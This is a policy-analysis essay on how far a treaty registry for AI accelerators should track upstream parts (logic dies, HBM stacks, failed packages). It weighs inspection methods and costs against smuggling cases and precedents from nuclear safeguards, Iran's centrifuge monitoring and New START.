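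None of this evidence is about AI accelerators. Much of it concerns parts that a buyer can solder onto a board, whereas a loose accelerator die is worthless to anyone who can't package it. Packaged accelerators that fail testing are more like those parts, and the temptation to sell them is much greater because a working accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A registry's designer should assume that some rejects will be sold unless someone accounts for them.

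SEMI E142, an industry standard, is already a suitable record format because it links each die's position on the wafer to its place in a finished package. Packaging contractors were slow to adopt it because their profit margins are small, according to Semiconductor Engineering, but some are now losing business without it. If a registry required E142 records, an inspector could list every die that never reached a package and ask to see it.

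### The destruction clause in the Scher draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the strictest rule for unwanted hardware. Broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned AI chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the treaty's technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. Parties may destroy chips only under oversight and by methods the technical body has approved, and they must submit a destruction certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell parts from such hardware without the body's express authorisation.

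The clause rightly puts the burden of proof on the owner, who has to account for an accelerator that looks dead until someone has verifiably destroyed it. An inspector doesn't have to show that it works. The clause also removes the incentive to report working units as broken, since both count equally towards the owner's total.

The clause clearly covers an accelerator that fails in a data centre, but it is less clear whether it covers factory rejects. The draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits *designed* mainly for AI, so a logic die seems to qualify even if it fails. A failed HBM stack that never reached a package doesn't seem to qualify, because memory isn't a processor. The ban on salvage wouldn't cover it either, since nobody has to remove it from a package. The draft's annexes should extend the clause to loose memory stacks and partly assembled packages.

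Existing write-offs require much less proof. EY's tax guide *公司稅務遵循大小事* (2023) explains that a company in Taiwan can deduct the loss on scrapped stock if officials witness its destruction or if the company relies on an accountant's audit report instead. The bonded-goods regulations require plants to destroy production waste in front of park, customs and tax officials only if customs has not approved a standard loss rate for the product. With an approved rate, a plant can write off the expected losses by calculation. If the real losses are smaller, the plant may have good parts left over that no longer appear in its accounts.

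Paper records can be wrong even when customs has cleared the goods. The Taiwanese Supreme Administrative Court ruling *最高行政法院判決 109年度上字第917號* concerns eight pallets of wafers, unrelated to accelerators, that a company declared for export to China in March 2013. The ship left, and the documents showed the wafers as exported. About four weeks later, officers checking the dock found five of the pallets in a container bound for Taiwan's main island. A registry that accepted the export papers as proof would have closed the entries for all eight pallets.

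### Witnessing, sampling and weighing

Inspectors can watch every item being destroyed, check a sample, or weigh what remains. Public information on prices is scarce. A rule from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs allows a fee for removing scrap from its parks but doesn't set an amount. It is easier to compare the three methods by how much of the inspectors' time they take. Each month the example plant has 10,000 failed packages and 10,000 wafer films with failed dies still on them.

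Witnessed destruction gives the best assurance. If an inspector needs a minute to identify each package and a minute to compare each film with its wafer map, the work takes about 330 hours a month, or roughly two full-time inspectors. This is a reasonable expense for a plant whose monthly output is worth billions of dollars. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

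A witness can still be deceived about what goes into the shredder, as officials allegedly were about dummy servers in the Supermicro case. Inspectors should therefore read each package's die identifiers before shredding, and X-ray or open some of the packages that no longer respond. A machine that breaks packages into large pieces could also leave usable memory intact, because an HBM stack is only about a centimetre across.

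Sampling takes much less time. If a thief has replaced 500 of the 10,000 failed packages with empty ones, an inspector who examines 46 at random has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake, according to the IAEA formula for random checks. At half an hour each, that takes 23 hours. If a more careful thief replaced only 50 a month, each month's sample would have about a 79 percent chance of missing them. But the chance of missing them ten months in a row is 0.79¹⁰, or about 10 percent, and by then the thief would have only 500 packages.

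Sampling doesn't stop packages from going missing after the inspector leaves, so the plant should seal the lot before the check and keep it on camera until it is destroyed. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in use for similar purposes, according to a description that Scher and colleagues quote. A seal doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as a break is visible. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI hardware controls in general.

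**Weighing the residue** takes only minutes per load, but it proves the least. A die of 800 square millimetres weighs about 1.4 grams at the thickness of a standard wafer, so the 8,000 dies that matter in the running example weigh less than 12 kilograms. A good scale could detect the loss of that much from a month's 260 kilograms of failed dies, but not if somebody had replaced it with blank silicon. Plants have plenty of harmless silicon, including test wafers like the one a Reddit user claimed to have found in a bin at TSMC's Nanjing plant. According to PC Gamer's *TSMC takes 'chip binning' to a whole new level*, that wafer carried only dummy circuits. Counting whole dies or packages before destruction is better than weighing, but it doesn't show whether they are genuine either.

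It is probably best to witness the destruction of every failed package but only a sample of failed dies, since a die still needs scarce memory and a packaging line to be usable. The waste contractor can be checked by weight, since its delivery should weigh as much as the plant's shipment. The destruction certificate should list the identifiers, method, date and witnesses so that the registry can close each entry.

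### Large losses and recyclers

Scrap rates can rise suddenly. After an earthquake in January 2025, TSMC estimated that up to 20,000 wafers in production could be affected, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC reports up to 20,000 wafers may be scrapped due to earthquake* (2025). Some years earlier, a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, had forced the company to scrap tens of thousands of wafers. Nvidia was reportedly among the customers affected (Williams, *TSMC $550 Million Blunder Destroyed Thousands Of NVIDIA GPU Wafers*).

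The earlier estimate was that 160 to 270 wafers, about 1 percent of 20,000, are enough for 8,000 working dies. Some wafers that a plant scraps as a precaution may be good. Two inspectors could not check that many wafers in the usual time, so the plant should seal the affected lots and store them until they can be inspected, even if its managers want the space.

Recyclers come last in the chain and are often the least supervised. Mobility Engineering's *Counterfeit Electronic Parts* describes a case from a 2011 US Senate hearing in which subcontractors bought transistors from a company that both recycled and distributed parts. The transistors had earlier been sold as electronic scrap but appeared to be in their original packaging. The chip industry association SIA reports that counterfeiters often take chips from electronic waste and mark them as newer or better ones. A company that destroys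 accelerators for the registry should therefore not be allowed to sell chips.

TSMC requires its recycling contractors to report their sales of recycled products every month. A verifier could use these reports, though the contractors write them and they are meant to ensure proper waste treatment. Some scrap stays in the industry, because TSMC has developed a way to grind and clean scrap wafers and cut them into dummy dies, blank pieces that stabilise its CoWoS packages. TSMC puts the saving at NT$700 million. Grinding destroys the circuits thoroughly, so the treaty's technical body could reasonably authorise it as a form of destruction. Inspectors would have to witness the grinding and exclude the dummy dies when they count the silicon in a package.

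### Keeping rejects for failure analysis

Manufacturers will object that they can't destroy every reject promptly, because engineers need some of them to find out what went wrong. This is a good objection, since without failure analysis yields would improve more slowly and the plant would produce more rejects for inspectors to watch.

The draft treaty's clause lets a manufacturer delay destroying a reject for as long as it likes, provided that it counts the reject as functional. But engineers often cut or grind a chip to see inside it, which could count as destruction without oversight. The technical body could give laboratories standing permission to do this if they record each chip and keep the remains.

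Most rejects don't need to go to a laboratory. If engineers kept 1 percent of the example plant's failed packages for six months each, they would have about 600 at any time. If all of these worked, they would provide 1,500 H100-equivalents, well below the 10,000 mark but far above the treaty's limit of 16. The laboratory would therefore have to be a declared site where inspectors could ask to see any package on the list.

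Taiwan's bonded-goods regulations contain a similar compromise. A company with customs approval can write off research materials as it uses them, without official witnesses. It must keep the usage records for three years, and anything that inspectors find unused after a reasonable time goes back on the ledger. For accelerator parts, the registry should add an identifier for each item and a deadline for the analysis. A laboratory that misses the deadline can ask for more time, but only after showing an inspector the part.

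## How far upstream registration should reach

Every record described so far takes work to keep, and many of them contain trade secrets. A registry's designer therefore has to decide how early in production the entries should begin. Four designs cover most of the range:

- A unit-level registry lists each accelerator that passes final test.
- A die registry adds the die identifiers from wafer test. A die's entry stays open until the die is in a registered accelerator or an inspector has verified its destruction.
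- A die-and-memory registry also compares the HBM stacks that memory makers sell with the stacks in packages, stock and scrap.
- A full chain of custody follows every significant part, including interposers, substrates and boards, with a signed receipt at each handover.

In the table, "yes" means that inspectors would probably have found the diversion if they had checked the records against the hardware. Published proposals rarely estimate a registry's cost or number of sites, so the figures for sites and inspectors are rough guesses. BIS's first list of approved packagers had 24 companies, which suggests about 30 upstream sites for a die registry, including the main foundries and test contractors. Memory makers might add ten sites. The makers and distributors of all the other parts could bring the total to 300. The cost estimate assumes three inspectors per site at $300,000 a year each.

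| | Unit-level registry | Die registry | Die-and-memory registry | Full chain of custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huawei's HBM stockpile | No | No | Only stacks sold after the registry began | Only stacks sold after the registry began |
| HBM exported with weak processors | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supermicro, Megaspeed and Gigabyte servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
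| Samples sold second-hand | Only with an entry at first power-on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rejects that return to the market | No | Dies and packages | Dies and packages | Yes, including HBM stacks |
| Upstream sites | None | 30 | 40 | 300 |
| Inspectors' cost per year | None upstream | $27 million | $36 million | $270 million |
| Commercial data that inspectors see | Sales and customers | Also wafer output and die yields | Also memory sales, stocks and packaging yields | Also suppliers and production schedules |

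Die identifiers make the biggest difference, because they would have exposed the largest diversion of parts and also cover samples and most rejects. Reconciling memory also covers the HBM cases but involves about ten more sites. A full chain of custody would cost more than seven times as much and extend coverage only to the memory makers' own rejects. It would also show who last held a missing part, which helps an investigator but rarely reveals a loss that the other accounts have missed.

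Inspectors' pay is a weak argument against extensive records. Inspectors for a die-and-memory registry would cost about $6 per accelerator, and those for a full chain of custody about $46, spread over the 5.9 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. Even if these guesses are several times too low, the cost would be tiny compared with an accelerator's price. For comparison, the IAEA estimates in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that verifying Iran's commitments under its 2015 nuclear deal and an additional inspection agreement costs €10.4 million a year.

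Interrupting production could cost much more. The example plant from the section on packaging makes 190,000 working accelerators a month. If they sell for $30,000 each, stopping the line for a one-day stock count would delay about $190 million of sales. A registry that needs frequent counts should let the plant count during planned maintenance, or section by section while the rest of the line runs.

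### The case for stopping at finished units

Nobody can use dies to train a model until someone packages them with memory, and few plants in the world can do that well. If inspectors watch those plants and register everything that leaves them, a thief has nowhere to get stolen parts packaged. A registry could then ignore thousands of shipments between foundries, test contractors and memory makers.

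Most documented smuggling has also involved finished hardware. Epoch AI lists twelve cases of alleged diversion to China by the end of 2025, all involving finished accelerators, usually in servers. They total about 157,000 accelerators, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Reading a few accelerators' own identifiers would have exposed the dummy servers, but die records would not have.

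Registering every die and memory stack also produces false alarms. The example plant receives 420,000 good dies and 1.68 million HBM stacks a month. If one item in 10,000 is recorded wrongly, inspectors who track every item will have 210 discrepancies a month to resolve at this plant alone. At an hour each, this would take more than one full-time inspector, and almost none of the discrepancies will be thefts. Inspectors who get used to harmless errors may overlook a real loss.

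A narrow registry is also easier to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring may be politically difficult because of the access it requires, and say it becomes easier when fewer governments must take part. A few American vendors could supply most of the entries for finished accelerators, but die records would need Taiwan's cooperation and memory records would need South Korea's. If these negotiations delayed the whole registry by two years, it would miss far more finished accelerators than it would ever catch by tracking parts.

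### The case for including dies and memory

Huawei had its own designs and access to packaging lines, so the claim that no one could use stolen parts was wrong in its case. Sophgo's orders and the HBM purchases came before any finished unit existed, so a unit-level registry could not have recorded them, however good the inspections were.

Those cases are also large compared with server smuggling. By the lower estimate, Sophgo obtained 2 million dies. Even if a processor with two of them is worth only half an H100, they represent 500,000 H100-equivalents, provided that Huawei had enough memory and few packages failed. That is more than all twelve cases on Epoch AI's list combined, and close to Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all compute smuggled into China through 2025 (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million).

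Epoch AI's list can't show that diversion of parts is rare, because Epoch AI set out to count chips and servers. Its model assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Epoch AI also notes that resellers are easier to find than buyers who arrange their own imports, because resellers have to attract customers. A government that assembles stolen dies for its own use doesn't advertise, so diversion of parts is probably even harder for outsiders to discover.

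Stockpiles are another reason to start early. Chinese buyers acquired millions of memory stacks in the last weeks before the US export rule applied, and these could still go into accelerators years later. A registry that added memory only after a treaty took effect would have to rely on its members' declarations for any memory made earlier. Recording a die costs little while the plant is already testing it, and a die that has since disappeared can't be tested.

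*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would go further upstream than any of the four designs. Its proposed list of items to track includes lithography machines, photomasks (the master patterns for printing circuits), specialty gases, and the machines that bond dies and stack memory. Its precedent is the US law on conflict minerals, under which companies document the origin of their tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold and outside auditors check the documents. Tracking machines would help against a secret chip plant, but it would not have helped against Sophgo, because TSMC made the dies on machines that were where they were supposed to be. The paper's proposal that chipmakers log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, as part of a system of production quotas, fits that case better.

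The case for including dies seems stronger than the case for stopping at finished units. The best argument for a narrower registry is that a verifier with few staff should first make sure its inspectors can reliably identify a finished accelerator, since die records are of little use to an agency that accepts serial-number stickers as proof.

### Would tracking from fabrication be enough?

Koopmanschap and Barten think so, "as of today". In the arrangement they assess, verifiers follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a controlled data centre. Governments refuse transfers to anywhere else by default, and any chip plant that verifiers can't track must stop production. If tracking failed, governments could halt all production of new chips, because there are only a handful of chip plants, packagers, memory makers and lithography suppliers.

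This judgement assumes that the governments concerned cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those omissions matter a great deal for SMIC, which makes dies for Huawei. If inspectors couldn't track its output, SMIC would have to stop making them, and only China could order that. Without China, the arrangement would still cover TSMC's dies and most of the world's HBM, but it would not be sufficient.

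The judgement also depends on supply staying concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is unlikely to spread out in the coming years, while Ansari warns that the period in which concentration makes hardware governance workable is getting shorter. Each may be right about a different part of the supply chain. TSMC's lead in advanced logic looks secure for now, but CXMT is expanding its HBM production and other companies are adding packaging capacity. Ansari worries mainly about controls built into chips, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Records of parts can start sooner because they use files that companies already keep.

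A third assumption concerns the starting stock. Koopmanschap and Barten divide hardware into existing chips, which parties declare or inspectors find, and new chips, which verifiers track. A die made before the agreement but packaged afterwards doesn't fit well into either group. Tracking would be enough only with an initial count of loose dies and memory.

The size of the prohibited cluster makes less difference. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as the size limit falls, but they find no size at which tracking stops working. They expect secret chip plants to become feasible only at much lower limits, and suggest tracking chipmaking machines when that happens, so it seems reasonable to leave the machines to export controls for now.

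### Which trade secrets would inspectors see?

Companies have good reasons to resist broad record-keeping. A competitor who knew TSMC's yields could estimate its costs, and a list of wafer orders would show which products its customers were planning. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever holds the data. Among other remedies, they propose limiting verification to large-scale computing. For parts, this would mean recording only designs that go into data-centre accelerators, not processors for phones and cars.

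Nuclear inspections offer several other remedies. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for inspection agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Under it, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and inspectors can study sensitive designs on the country's premises without taking copies. A country must consent to each inspector. If it keeps refusing, the matter goes to the agency's governing board.

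Under the model agreement, a country can also have a separate accounting area drawn around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without watching the process itself. This would hide a foundry's methods but not its yield, because yield is the number of good dies leaving the area divided by the number of candidate dies, and someone has to see both numbers. However, inspectors could read them at the plant and report only the unaccounted-for quantity to other governments. The IAEA states its own conclusions in this form, giving the amount of material unaccounted for in each area and the accuracy of that figure.

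Customers' names are harder to protect. A registry that hid them from inspectors would have missed the Sophgo diversion. Inspectors need to know who received each lot, but the inspectors' governments and the public usually don't. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. The *New START Treaty*, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, gives missiles unique identifiers but bars both sides from publishing them without agreement.

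A central database of every die and its owner would be an attractive target for spies. The registry could instead leave detailed records with the companies and hold only the cryptographic commitments that Cankaya proposes, along with a list of open discrepancies. That would answer most confidentiality objections to a die-and-memory registry. It would work less well for a full chain of custody, because hundreds of small suppliers would have to keep reliable records for years.

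### Uranium before and after purification

Nuclear inspectors don't follow uranium from the mine, because INFCIRC/153 exempts mining and ore processing. Full accounting begins when uranium pure enough to enrich or make into fuel leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction.

Before that point, a country only has to report the quantity, composition and destination of uranium it exports for nuclear use to a country without nuclear weapons, and the quantity and composition of what it imports. A later agreement with EU countries, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and its partners, asks for more information about large amounts of early-stage uranium, but states that this "does not require detailed nuclear material accountancy".

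The rules also become stricter as the material gets closer to use in a weapon. INFCIRC/153 lets a country exempt small amounts from inspection. For enriched uranium, the limit is one kilogram after a conversion. At 20 percent enrichment or more, the converted weight is

weight × enrichment

and below 20 percent it is

weight × 5 × enrichment²

A country could exempt 80 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent, but only 1.1 kilograms enriched to 90 percent. The limit for natural uranium, which is not enriched, is ten tonnes.

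Full accounts for accelerators should likewise begin where a material becomes specialised, with simple totals before that. Blank wafers can become any kind of chip, so a foundry's monthly total is enough. Each wafer should get an entry once it carries an accelerator's circuits, and each HBM stack should get one once it is finished. The graduated limits also support treating a failed package more strictly than the loose parts it contains.

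The comparison fails because uranium goes through one sequence of steps, while an accelerator combines parts from several. No single threshold like uranium purity covers both dies and memory, so each part needs its own starting point for registration. Chip designs also change every year or two, whereas the enrichment required for a bomb does not, so a registry would have to keep revising its definitions, giving parties more chances to dispute them.

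### Centrifuge rotors and bellows in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an unusually thorough form of component accounting. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. Under the deal, the IAEA continuously monitored the places and equipment that Iran used to make centrifuge rotor tubes, which spin, and bellows, the flexible joints in the rotor. A country that wanted a secret enrichment plant would need many of both, so inspectors could use records of these parts to detect a plant they had never visited.

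The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to reduce its compliance in May 2019 and stopped complying altogether in February 2021, which ended the IAEA's access to the workshops. In June 2022 Iran removed the agency's cameras and other monitoring equipment. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" about how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has made and still has, and that it can't restore it.

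Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants for another three years. Shortly before Israel and the United States attacked the plants in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency knew of more than 20,000 centrifuges there. It did not know how many others Iran had built since 2021. A unit-level registry has the same weakness, because it can record every declared accelerator accurately without showing how many undeclared ones exist.

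The uncertainty has continued since the attacks. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group, noted in June that the IAEA does not report the condition of known centrifuge workshops such as TESA Karaj and Kalaye Electric, both attacked in 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed nuclear sites by mid-November, and Iran had not let them inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. Without the rotor records, nobody outside Iran can say how many centrifuges such a plant might contain.

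Component records lose much of their value if they have a gap, and accelerator plants produce so much that even a short gap matters. The example plant finishes 200,000 packages a month, or 4,000 in less than 15 hours. More than 10,000 H100-equivalents could go missing in a day without monitoring, although customers would notice if most of a day's output failed to arrive. A treaty should specify in advance what happens when access ends, for instance that the plant must stop production, and copies of the records should be kept outside the country.

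The outlook for accelerators is better than it was for Iran's centrifuges, for two reasons. Iran made its centrifuges at home, so one government could end all access to the workshops. Most accelerators contain parts from several countries, so if one country expelled inspectors, they could still use records from the others to set an upper limit on how much was missing. The identifier fused into each die would also survive a gap in inspections. Inspectors who returned after a year could read the identifiers in working accelerators and reconstruct part of what the plant had made, though not what somebody had hidden. These advantages would disappear for a country that made all of its own parts.

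### Missiles counted by their first stage

Some long-range missiles are stored and moved in separate rocket stages. If a treaty counted only assembled missiles, a country could keep hundreds in pieces. The *New START Treaty* prevented this by treating the first stage as the whole missile. START I, the 1991 treaty that preceded it, already had the same wording, as the text published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor shows. New START also covered a heavy bomber from the time its airframe first left the assembly building, even if the rest of the aircraft was incomplete.

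A new missile became subject to the treaty between the United States and Russia when it first left the production plant. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, a summary by a Washington nonprofit, says the country that made it had to notify the other within 48 hours. The two countries didn't need to station inspectors permanently at the factories for this.

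New START shows that a treaty can count one indispensable part as the whole item. For accelerators, that part would be the logic die. If a treaty counted every two loose dies of the hypothetical accelerator as one unit, an owner couldn't stay below a limit by postponing assembly. Fourteen loose dies would cross the draft treaty's limit, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove that the owner also had memory. Packaging plants would need an exception for dies on the production line, since the example plant has 800,000 of them in stock.

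But dies are much smaller than rocket stages and far more numerous. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while a single packaging plant handles hundreds of thousands of dies a month. Notices of departure work for objects that satellites may see on a railway car, but a notice about dies needs identifiers and seals to back it up. Counting dies also doesn't reveal missing memory, which matters if the builder makes its own dies.

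The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that spare missiles mattered less under New START because the treaty also limited the launchers they could be fired from. Accelerators have no equivalent limit, since almost any building with enough power and cooling can house them. Packaging lines are the closest thing to a launcher, and they are scarce today but may not be for long.

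### A decision rule

A registry should extend to a part when the accelerators obtainable from its undetected loss exceed the tolerated amount and no other record would show the loss. Let L be the largest number of parts that could disappear during the agreement without existing records revealing it, k the number of those parts in one accelerator, and T the number of unregistered accelerators that the parties tolerate. The first condition is then

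L / k > T

This assumes that the builder has all the other parts and that every package works, which is the safe assumption for a verifier. For T, the two amounts used so far are 4,000 of the hypothetical accelerators, which equal 10,000 H100s, and seven, which exceed the draft treaty's limit.

The second condition keeps the list short. Another record can substitute for registration only if someone outside the suspected company keeps it and checks it against the hardware. TSMC's own sales records, for example, did not reveal the Sophgo diversion.

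| Part | Loss that could go unnoticed | Accelerators obtainable | Would another record show it? | Add to the registry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 million, as in the Sophgo case | 1 million | No | Yes |
| HBM stacks | 320,000 in 2026, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate | 40,000 | Not if the builder has its own dies | Yes |
| Failed packages | 2,000 a month for each point of uncertainty about yield | 24,000 a year | No | Yes |
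| Interposers | Unknown, since older plants can make them | None without dies and memory | Yes, the die and memory records | No |
| Boards | Unknown, since many companies make them | None without packages | Yes, the packages' own entries | Only as a package's location |

With a tolerance of 4,000 accelerators, the rule leads to the die-and-memory registry. Dies and HBM both qualify because some builders already have one and need only the other. If every possible builder had to take both from monitored plants, good die records alone would reveal the loss, and the registry could leave out memory. A small country without a chip industry might be in that position, but China is not.

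A lower tolerance affects how exact the records must be more than which parts they must cover. To keep HBM losses below 32,000 stacks over ten years, a verifier can miss no more than 3,200 a year. Nvidia's accelerators alone will use about 47 million stacks in 2026, so this allows an error of one stack in 15,000. Careful counts at each handover might achieve that. If the tolerance were seven accelerators, counting would not be enough, and the parties would need either an identifier for every stack or a higher limit.

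A record also has to reveal the loss in time. IAEA (2026) mentions the agency's goal of detecting within a month the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb. Turning stolen dies into accelerators takes about eight weeks, if packaging and testing take as long as they do in the regular industry. Monthly accounts would give inspectors a few weeks to investigate before the first units were ready. The 90-day updates in the draft treaty would often come too late.

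The parties should apply the rule again whenever a new design or a new maker appears. If Chinese companies could supply a hidden builder with all the HBM it needed, stacks missing from South Korea would no longer let it assemble more accelerators. The registry could then stop reconciling foreign memory and move the inspectors who did that work to the foundries and packaging plants.
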